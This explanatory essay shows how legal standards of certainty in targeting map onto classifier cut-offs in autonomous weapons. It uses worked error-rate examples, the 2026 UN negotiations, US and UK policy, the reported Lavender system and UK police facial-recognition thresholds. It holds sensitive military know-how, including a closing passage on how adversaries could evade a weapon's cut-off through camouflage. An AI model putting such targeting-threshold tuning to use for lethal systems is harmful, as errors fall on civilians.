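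The ICRC commentary requires an attacker to seek additional information in case of slight doubt. This is easy to misread as a cut-off of 100%, which no classifier could meet, but it more closely resembles a band of scores in which a weapon holds fire and gathers more information. Spain's doctrine similarly calls for an attacker in doubt to seek further information until reaching reasonable certainty. Neither source specifies what a weapon should do if it has no way left to get more information.

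Governments can also adopt stricter rules as a matter of policy. President Barack Obama's guidance of May 2013 covered strikes on terrorist suspects outside areas of active hostilities, many of them by drones. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured, but gave no percentage for either. Later presidents changed these rules, which they could do because the guidance was policy.

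The "reasonable certainty" in NATO's definition of positive identification may be a policy standard. Sari treats such operational standards as tools for applying the law, not as evidence of how much certainty the law requires. A weapon's designers could therefore meet the legal minimum and still fall short of their own force's rules of engagement.

### What each standard would allow on two missions

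Two hypothetical missions show how much these differences matter. In the first, a ship's gun defends against missiles near a civilian air route, where half the approaching objects are missiles and half are civilian aircraft. In the second, a munition searches a town where one object in 1,000 is a gun. Both use the classifier from the worked example, whose scores average 0 for non-targets and 3 for targets. Norway's 50% comes from its manual. The other probabilities are assumptions made only to get a result.

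| Standard | Probability required | Cut-off on the ship | Missiles engaged | Cut-off over the town | Guns attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 50% | 1.50 | 93% | 3.80 | 21% |
| No substantial doubt | 75% | 1.87 | 87% | 4.17 | 12% |
| Reasonable certainty | 90% | 2.23 | 78% | 4.53 | 6% |
| Hardly any doubt | 99% | 3.03 | 49% | 5.33 | 1% |

The cut-off depends more on the mission than on the standard of certainty. Even the weakest standard requires a higher cut-off over the town (3.80) than the strictest requires on the ship (3.03). Cut-offs may therefore differ less between two allies with different manuals than between two operations by the same army.

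At one end of the table, if the ship's crew had to be 99% sure, the gun would let about half the missiles through. At the other, a weapon over the town that met Norway's standard would miss four guns in five. Each of its attacks would be more likely than not to hit a gun, but a quarter would still be wrongful and hit something else.

The figures for the ship assume that the non-targets are civilian aircraft. The rules on doubt do not protect decoys or birds, so the gun could fire at a much lower score if those were the only non-targets. The legal question is how likely the object is to be protected, and a classifier that only separates missiles from everything else does not measure that.

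#### When the area does most of the work

A probability standard can also be too permissive. Suppose 90% of the vehicles in an area are guns. Even without a camera image, any vehicle there is more likely than not to be a gun. Under Norway's standard, read purely as a probability, the cut-off falls to 0.77. The weapon would attack objects that look more like ordinary non-targets than guns, and it would hit about 22% of the civilian vehicles it examined.

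Courts have rejected reasoning of this kind. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general tried for attacks on Sarajevo, argued that the attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. According to Sari, the appeals judges held that military and civilian objects must be distinguished case by case. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none, and they did not accept a mere assertion that enemy forces might have been there.

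These rulings suggest that an attacker needs some evidence about the object itself, though the judges did not have Bayes' rule in mind and nothing in the rulings forbids using knowledge of an area. Designers could therefore add a minimum score below which the weapon would never attack, however many guns were in the area. In the worked example that minimum would be 1.5, because a score above 1.5 is more common among guns than among non-targets.

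### Whether the required certainty should vary

Critics reject the ICRC commentary's standard of slight doubt as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari cites an observation that some doubt almost always remains when insurgents hide among civilians. If slight doubt barred an attack, the standard would stop nearly all strikes over the town, including many on real guns. The standard is even harder to apply on the ship, where the missile may arrive before more information does.

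Other expert texts set no fixed level of certainty. Under one manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, calls the required level "unsettled".

Sari, like Schmitt and Schauss before him, thinks it is a mistake to look for one threshold, because the required certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of misidentification. A commander who followed this approach might accept 60% certainty on the ship (a cut-off of 1.64), where the crew's lives depend on a decision within seconds, and demand 99% over the town (a cut-off of 5.33). The ship's gun would then engage 91% of the missiles, but the munition over the town would find only 1% of the guns.

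This approach fits the statistics and resembles the expected-cost rule. It also has the same weakness, since a commander who values a target highly enough can justify an attack on thin evidence. Haque's minimum standard would prevent that, but the variable approach has no such limit of its own. When a person makes a single decision, a reasonable colleague or a court can at least examine the reasons afterwards. For a weapon, somebody has to choose a specific number for each type of mission beforehand and put it into the software.

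#### The ICRC's limits on targets

The ICRC addresses the problem mainly through limits on what a weapon may attack and where. It distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, from those that become lawful targets through their use. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and protected again after they get off. Because the bus looks the same in both cases, even a perfect match with a profile of buses can't establish whether it is a lawful target. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons restricted to objects that are military by nature.

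The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on all autonomous weapons aimed at people, whatever confidence cut-off they use. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. A target may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. There is also a danger that police or armed groups will acquire these weapons.

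The ship's gun would satisfy the ICRC's limit on types of target, since missiles are military by nature. So would a munition that targets only guns. But the ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. That would rule out use in the town at any confidence score, and it would raise problems for the ship beside a civilian air route. The proposal is strict, but an inspector can check where a weapon was used more easily than the confidence score behind the attack.

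#### Whether the weapon itself must distinguish

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that the rule of distinction binds the attacker, not the weapon. An artillery shell cannot recognise a civilian, but nobody calls it unlawful for that reason. The law requires the gunners to aim it at a military objective. Similarly, a commander could lawfully send a weapon with poor recognition into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships.

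The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, places obligations under the law of war on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

This is a good argument against the view that a weapon must be able to recognise every civilian before any use of it can be lawful. It is much weaker when the munition is used over a town, because gunners aim a shell at a target they have chosen, while the munition's users have chosen only a type of target. The classifier's match determines whether the munition attacks the gun or the excavator, so the attackers can distinguish between them only as well as the classifier does.

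### Proportionality after a correct match

An attack can be unlawful even if the attacker is certain that the target is valid. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, it can prohibit an attack on a gun, which is a valid target, because a family is in the farmhouse next to it.

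The cut-off cannot identify these cases because the score describes only the gun, not the farmhouse. Suppose 4 of the 10 guns in an area stand beside inhabited houses. At a cut-off of 3, the weapon attacks an average of 5 guns, 2 of them beside houses. Raising the cut-off to 3.5 reduces these averages to 3.1 and 1.2, but the share beside houses is still 40%.

Timing makes proportionality harder to assess for an autonomous weapon. Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so, as Sari argues, users must first verify that the target is one. If they cannot complete that verification at launch, they cannot complete the proportionality assessment then either, because they do not know which target the weapon will find or who will be near it.

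They could estimate the worst case for the whole area, choose a munition with a small blast, or forbid attacks near buildings. They could also give the weapon a second classifier that looks for people around the target. That classifier would need its own cut-off, and a false negative would be its more dangerous error, because a person it missed might be killed. Neither classifier would provide the judgement still needed to weigh the expected deaths against the value of the gun.

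### When errors make a weapon indiscriminate

The law prohibits some weapons outright because they are indiscriminate by nature. According to the ICRC, these are weapons that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Separate rules prohibit indiscriminate attacks, which can be made even with a lawful weapon.

Neither prohibition sets a maximum error rate, and it is hard to see how one rate could serve for both. At a cut-off of 3, the worked example's classifier has the same false positive rate everywhere, but its precision falls from 79% to 27% when non-targets are about ten times as common. Over an otherwise empty sea, the same weapon might encounter only targets. It would therefore be hard to call its design inherently indiscriminate, even though an attack in which most matches are expected to be false could hardly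 be described as directed at military objectives.

A weapon whose classifier lies on the diagonal of the ROC graph is clearly unlawful, because it does no better than choosing objects at random. A real weapon will perform somewhere between that and perfect recognition. Its lawfulness will depend on where and how people use it, unless it performs so badly that no realistic use could be lawful.

An attacker may also not know the weapon's error rate. The expert group's draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances. To meet that test, users need to know about the weapon's errors and have some control over the damage. By the rule of three, a weapon that made no false matches in 300 independent encounters could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%. If it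 then examines 990 non-targets and can attack repeatedly, its users might expect anywhere from zero to about ten wrongful engagements.

Carrying only one warhead would limit the damage to one wrongful attack, but users still wouldn't know how likely that attack is. A longer test would help them estimate the likelihood but wouldn't limit the damage. It is even harder for users to anticipate what a weapon will do if its recognition changes through learning after activation, because the version in use is no longer the one that was tested. The ICRC cites this kind of opaque system as an example of a weapon that may be indiscriminate by nature.

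### The United Nations negotiations in 2026

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms and has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, their group of governmental experts drafted elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, in successive versions of a document called the rolling text.

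The draft of December 2025 deals with errors through testing and restrictions on use. Under it, states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations of where they will operate. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and take steps against automation bias. The draft sets no required level of certainty and no maximum error rate.

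Sari reports that the 5 June 2026 version of the draft would apply any such rules to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A system is still covered if people set the characteristics of possible targets beforehand, but not if those responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The gun-hunting munition would be covered, since its users choose only a category of target, but a drone locked onto a vehicle that its pilot had picked would not.

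#### "Adequately predictable and reliable"

The July draft of the group's report went further on performance. According to the ICRC, it required that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability, explainability, and testing in realistic and variable environments. The first requirement comes closest to a rule on error rates, but it does not specify what level is adequate, so a manufacturer and a government could both read the text correctly and still disagree about whether 99% is enough.

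The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for a ban on systems triggered by people and for the return of the earlier drafts' limit to objects that are military by nature.

On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that some of them did not regard even the general terms in this part as agreed under the law of war, or as having a shared meaning. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that he kept the paragraph and added clarification. He had also changed a requirement about understanding the weapons so that states would have to ensure the weapons can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee.

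The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week and described measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The measures were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

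The report is not binding. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the report was adopted that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgment set no standards beyond existing law. A state that accepts "more likely than not" today could endorse the report without raising its cut-off.

#### The November review conference

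States then had to decide at a review conference in Geneva whether to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November they agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for such negotiations.

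The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states at the conference wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia had argued in September that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could make that law easier to follow. It wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control the weapons.

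The new process runs until 2028. Its members decide by consensus, so a binding rule on reliability would need the agreement of the governments that opposed binding commitments in November. Until such a rule exists, each state will keep applying its own reading of how much doubt the law allows.

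## Who sets the cut-off, and how it has been moved in practice

Each state interprets the rules on doubt for itself, but people in its armed forces and at the companies that supply them have to turn those rules into a numerical cut-off. Some of these people never learn where the weapon will be used.

### Why the choice is one of policy

An engineer can give a commander the ROC curve, which shows the error rates at every cut-off. To choose a cut-off, someone also needs the base rate of real targets for the mission and a ratio for how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative.

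Intelligence staff can estimate the base rate, though they may get it wrong. Nobody can measure the cost ratio, because it depends on how one weighs the lives of the people in the area against the attacker's losses. The cut-off is therefore a policy decision, and two officers with the same evidence can disagree about the ratio without either having miscalculated.

A trained classifier reflects the base rate of guns in its training images, but that rate may be very different from the share of objects that are guns on a particular stretch of farmland.

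### Choices made before a commander sees the system

By the time the commander sees the weapon, its developers have already made choices that favour one type of error over the other, so he has less freedom than this account can imply.

The people who label the training images decide what counts as a target. If they label armed police as soldiers, the software learns to give armed police high scores. The commander cannot correct this later by raising the cut-off, because that would exclude soldiers as well as police.

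Developers can also make one error count for more during training. Suppose they multiply the penalty for missing a gun by 9, perhaps because their images contain few guns. If p is the real probability that a vehicle is a gun, an ideally trained network now gives it the score

s = 9p / (9p + 1 − p)

A vehicle with a 50% chance of being a gun scores 0.90. A commander who sets the cut-off at 0.90, believing this requires 90% certainty, will attack some vehicles that have only a 50% chance of being guns. He can correct for the weighting, since a score of 0.988 corresponds to a probability of 90%, but only if the developers tell him about it.

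Suppliers also choose the classifier. Because ROC curves can cross, a classifier that outperforms another at a loose cut-off may do worse at a strict one, so an army that later wants a strict cut-off may have bought the wrong classifier. The factory-default cut-off is easier to change than the classifier, but a unit needs time and some expertise to choose a replacement it can justify.

Developers therefore share in the decision, often without recording it. Counting a missed gun nine times favours one kind of harm over another, whether a programmer or a general chooses the weight, so the decision is not purely technical. But a rule that covered only the commander's setting would not affect the labels, which are set earlier.

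### From the developer to the operator

The work might typically be divided as follows.

| Who | What they decide | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Labels, error weights and the default cut-off | Where the weapon will be used |
| Programme office | The error rates that the contract demands | The traffic and decoys in a future war |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the weapon can be used lawfully, and on what conditions | The base rate on a given mission |
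| Commander | The area, duration and types of target, and the cut-off if it is adjustable | How training shaped the scores |
| Operator | Whether to launch and, if there is a link, whether to abort | Which object the weapon will find |

A programme office can set the cut-off through a contract that doesn't mention it. Suppose the contract for the weapon in the worked example requires it to find 90% of guns. The cut-off can be no higher than 1.72, and at that cut-off the false positive rate is 4.3%. Among 10 guns and 990 non-targets, the weapon would match 9 guns and 42 non-targets. If the contract also capped the false positive rate at 0.1%, no cut-off would meet both requirements with this classifier, which has a d′ of 3. The supplier would need one with a d′ of about 4.4.

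The commander and the operator know the most about the mission but have the least control over the software. If the supplier has locked the cut-off, a commander who thinks it is too low for a town can only restrict the area where the weapon operates, find another source of evidence or refuse to use the weapon.

### Directive 3000.09 and its pending revision

The main US rules on who decides are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous weapons but sets no cut-off or maximum error rate.

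The directive requires anyone who proposes to develop an autonomous weapon to pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, calls the review "incredibly rigorous" and notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

The review's practical effect is less clear. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) infers that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when commanders are likely to press hardest for a lower cut-off.

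Weapons must also allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this standard has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. An officer could therefore argue that choosing a cut-off before launch satisfies this requirement.

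A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security recommends that the update clarify the line between autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If officials still count the scattered tanks as the selected group, the swarm remains semi-autonomous while its software picks out individual tanks, and its developers may never have to justify the cut-off in a senior review.

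Policy also decides whether a person checks the software's matches. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether the drone attacks. If a new policy removed that operator and nobody changed the software, a cut-off chosen for suggesting targets would become the cut-off for attacking them. In the running example, removing the careful reviewer leads to five times as many wrongful attacks.

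### The British debate on choosing each target

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. Since 2022, British policy has been that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it should be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not observe the same limits. He said this did not depart from government policy.

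Carns can claim consistency because the policy doesn't say what the person has to do. Approving each target would satisfy it, and so might approving a cut-off, an area and a type of target before launch. In the second case, whoever approves the cut-off takes over part of the work of the person who used to look at each vehicle.

The Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme intended to help the army find and strike targets faster. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that, after Britain joined the UN consensus on preparing an instrument on autonomous weapons, defence minister Luke Pollard repeated that people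 must remain responsible for decisions on force.

The strongest practical reason for removing the person is jamming, which can cut a drone's link just when it finds a target. If the drone may then attack alone, it should at least switch to a stricter cut-off. In the running example, raising the cut-off from 2 to 2.7 would match the careful reviewer's precision, though the drone would find fewer guns.

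### Lavender

The best-known account of officers moving a cut-off in war comes from Gaza. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine published *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. *Lavender* identifies them only by initials. Fortune (2024) reports that the magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

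According to the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army had to decide how high a rating made someone a suspect. One officer said the number of people marked kept changing with where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. When the army defined operatives more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

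The officer's description covers two different changes. Lowering the required rating marks more people under the same definition of an operative. Widening the definition changes who counts as a correct match, so a police officer who was a false positive can become a true positive. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". If so, part of the decision about whom to mark was made in training, before anyone set the cut-off.

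In the first weeks of the war, the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people, +972 Magazine reports. Officers did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, to confirm that the target was a man, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check would catch a mistake if the target's telephone had passed to a woman, but it would not catch a male police officer marked in error.

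Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. A strike on a wrongly marked man could also kill his relatives, so each false positive was likely to do more harm than one death.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. If that is right, the cut-off determined only whom the analysts looked at, whereas in the six officers' account it largely determined whom the army bombed. Neither side has published records that would settle the matter.

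#### What the 10% error measured

The investigation reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases.

On this account, the 10% must be a share of the people marked (a false discovery rate), not of everyone rated. About 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, so a 10% false positive rate would have produced more than 200,000 wrongly marked people, but the list had only 37,000.

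Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, chance alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. But the figure has larger weaknesses than chance:

- It applies only to the cut-off at which staff drew the sample. Suppose 27,000 people were marked with 10% errors, and a lower bar then added 10,000 names of which 40% were wrong. The list would contain 6,700 errors, or 18%.
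- Affiliation with Hamas does not make someone a lawful target, since Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration.
- If the staff used the same intelligence as the software, they may have repeated its mistakes.
- A sample of marked people cannot show how many fighters the system missed, so the army could not have used it to compare the two errors.

Later commentary supports the claim that review was weak but includes no new measurement of the error rate. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity with US defence contracts, said that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. Kovar was giving his opinion as an outside expert, unlike the six officers, who described their own work.

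### A police cut-off raised and then lowered

British police have also moved a cut-off, and the evidence for this case is better. Their software compares pictures of unknown suspects, such as security camera images, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns those that score above the cut-off. A wrong match can make an innocent person a suspect, though a trained user and an investigating officer are supposed to review every match first.

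The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. The test included 3,513 searches for people in a test database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people not in it.

| Cut-off | Correct person found | False match, all searches | False match, searches for Black women | False match, searches for white women |
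|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.75 finds another 2.1% of the people who are in the database, but raises false matches from 0.2% to 13.1% of searches for people who are not in it. The extra false matches are very unevenly distributed.

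Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher cut-off that greatly reduced the bias. The following month it reversed the order because forces complained about getting fewer investigative leads. The council's documents show that the higher cut-off had reduced the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*, Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, one of the council's leads, confirmed "the decision to revert to the original algorithm threshold" and said it was made to protect the public.

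Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the police's setting, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches when the right person is in the database. On the laboratory's curve, that rate suggests a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower. At those cut-offs, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who are not in the database produce a false match.

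#### Whether the lost leads were real

At about 25,000 searches a month, the higher cut-off would have reduced the number of searches with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. The police treated this as a loss, but these figures do not show how many of the missing matches were correct.

In the laboratory's test, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of photographs from real cases, most of the missing leads would have been false. But the test pictures were generally good, and the laboratory warns that scores change with image quality. With blurred pictures from security cameras, the higher cut-off might also have lost many correct matches. The police could have found out by following up a sample of the missing leads. Two years later, inspectors found that forces still "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology,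 according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

The police had some reason to think that review would catch errors. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. But the inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting.

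Responsibility was also divided. Jones (2025), a Home Office minister, said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that her department provided the system and the forces used it. But the chiefs' council changed the cut-off. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

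### Rules for governing the choice

Some police forces that use live facial recognition already limit who can lower the cut-off. South Wales Police uses 0.64 and allows a lower number only "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Suffolk Police, whose software uses a different scale, normally stays at or above 0.55. Its authorising officer may go lower with good reason, such as just after a terrorist attack, PoliticsHome reports.

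These rules don't require anyone to state how many errors a lower number will cause, or how many would be too many. The Home Office has set no acceptable share of misidentifications for live facial recognition, according to Jones (2026), in *Police*. For a weapon, a military could require more:

- A named person signs for the cut-off, after reading the developer's account of labels, error weights and test results.
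- That person writes down the estimated base rate, where it came from and the cost ratio.
- The approval gives a permitted range, and the commander may choose any cut-off within it.
- A log records every change, with the time, the reason, the software version and the person responsible.
- The approval lapses when the weapon moves to a different area or the intelligence becomes too old.

Suppose an officer signs off on a mission in an area with 10 guns and 990 non-targets, and treats attacking a non-target as 9 times as bad as missing a gun. The best cut-off is 3.76, at which the weapon would attack 2.2 guns and 0.08 non-targets on average. The officer allows the cut-off to range from 3.53, the best value if that ratio were halved, to 3.99, the best value if it were doubled.

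The unit then moves to an area with 10 guns among 10,000 objects. At the same cut-off, it can still expect to attack 2.2 guns, but also 0.85 non-targets. The officer approved a cost ratio of 9, but the same cut-off now corresponds to a ratio of 0.9. Keeping the ratio at 9 would require a cut-off of 4.53, which is outside the permitted range, so the unit would need a new approval just to keep the same policy.

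The officer should state the cost ratio before seeing how many targets each cut-off finds. Otherwise the officer can easily choose the number of strikes first and then write down whatever ratio justifies it. The police reversal shows the pressure to lower a cut-off, since forces noticed the leads they had lost far more readily than the innocent people who were no longer wrongly matched.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them and can compare them with what happened. Police forces have to audit 1% of their retrospective facial recognition records, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two had audited the correct number and seven had not appointed an auditor. For British weapons, records of the outcomes may also be missing. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for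 failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, an auditor could check whether an officer had followed the procedure, but not whether the error estimates were accurate.

#### Secrecy, speed and enemy exploitation

Militaries often cannot publish cut-offs, because adversaries would learn them, but they can still show them to a cleared inspector or a parliamentary committee. They could also publish the procedure, the audit results and the number of wrongful engagements some time after an operation.

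A better objection is that getting approval can take too long. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time to get a signature, so the cut-offs have to be approved beforehand, with different ones for open sea and for a civilian air route. Officers planning a search over a town usually have more time. The rules for that search could let anyone raise the cut-off at once but require a signature to lower it. The same rule would be dangerous on the ship, where a higher cut-off lets more missiles through.

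An enemy who knows the rules may also exploit them, by camouflaging its guns until they score just below the cut-off or by moving them across the boundary of an approved area. Camouflaging them reliably would require the classifier as well as the cut-off, because a score means little without the classifier that produced it. An enemy that captures an intact weapon may get both. Letting the commander vary the cut-off within a permitted range helps a little. The boundary is harder to protect, because the enemy can infer it from where attacks stop. If approval lapses at the boundary, a gun that the weapon could have hit will sometimes escape.
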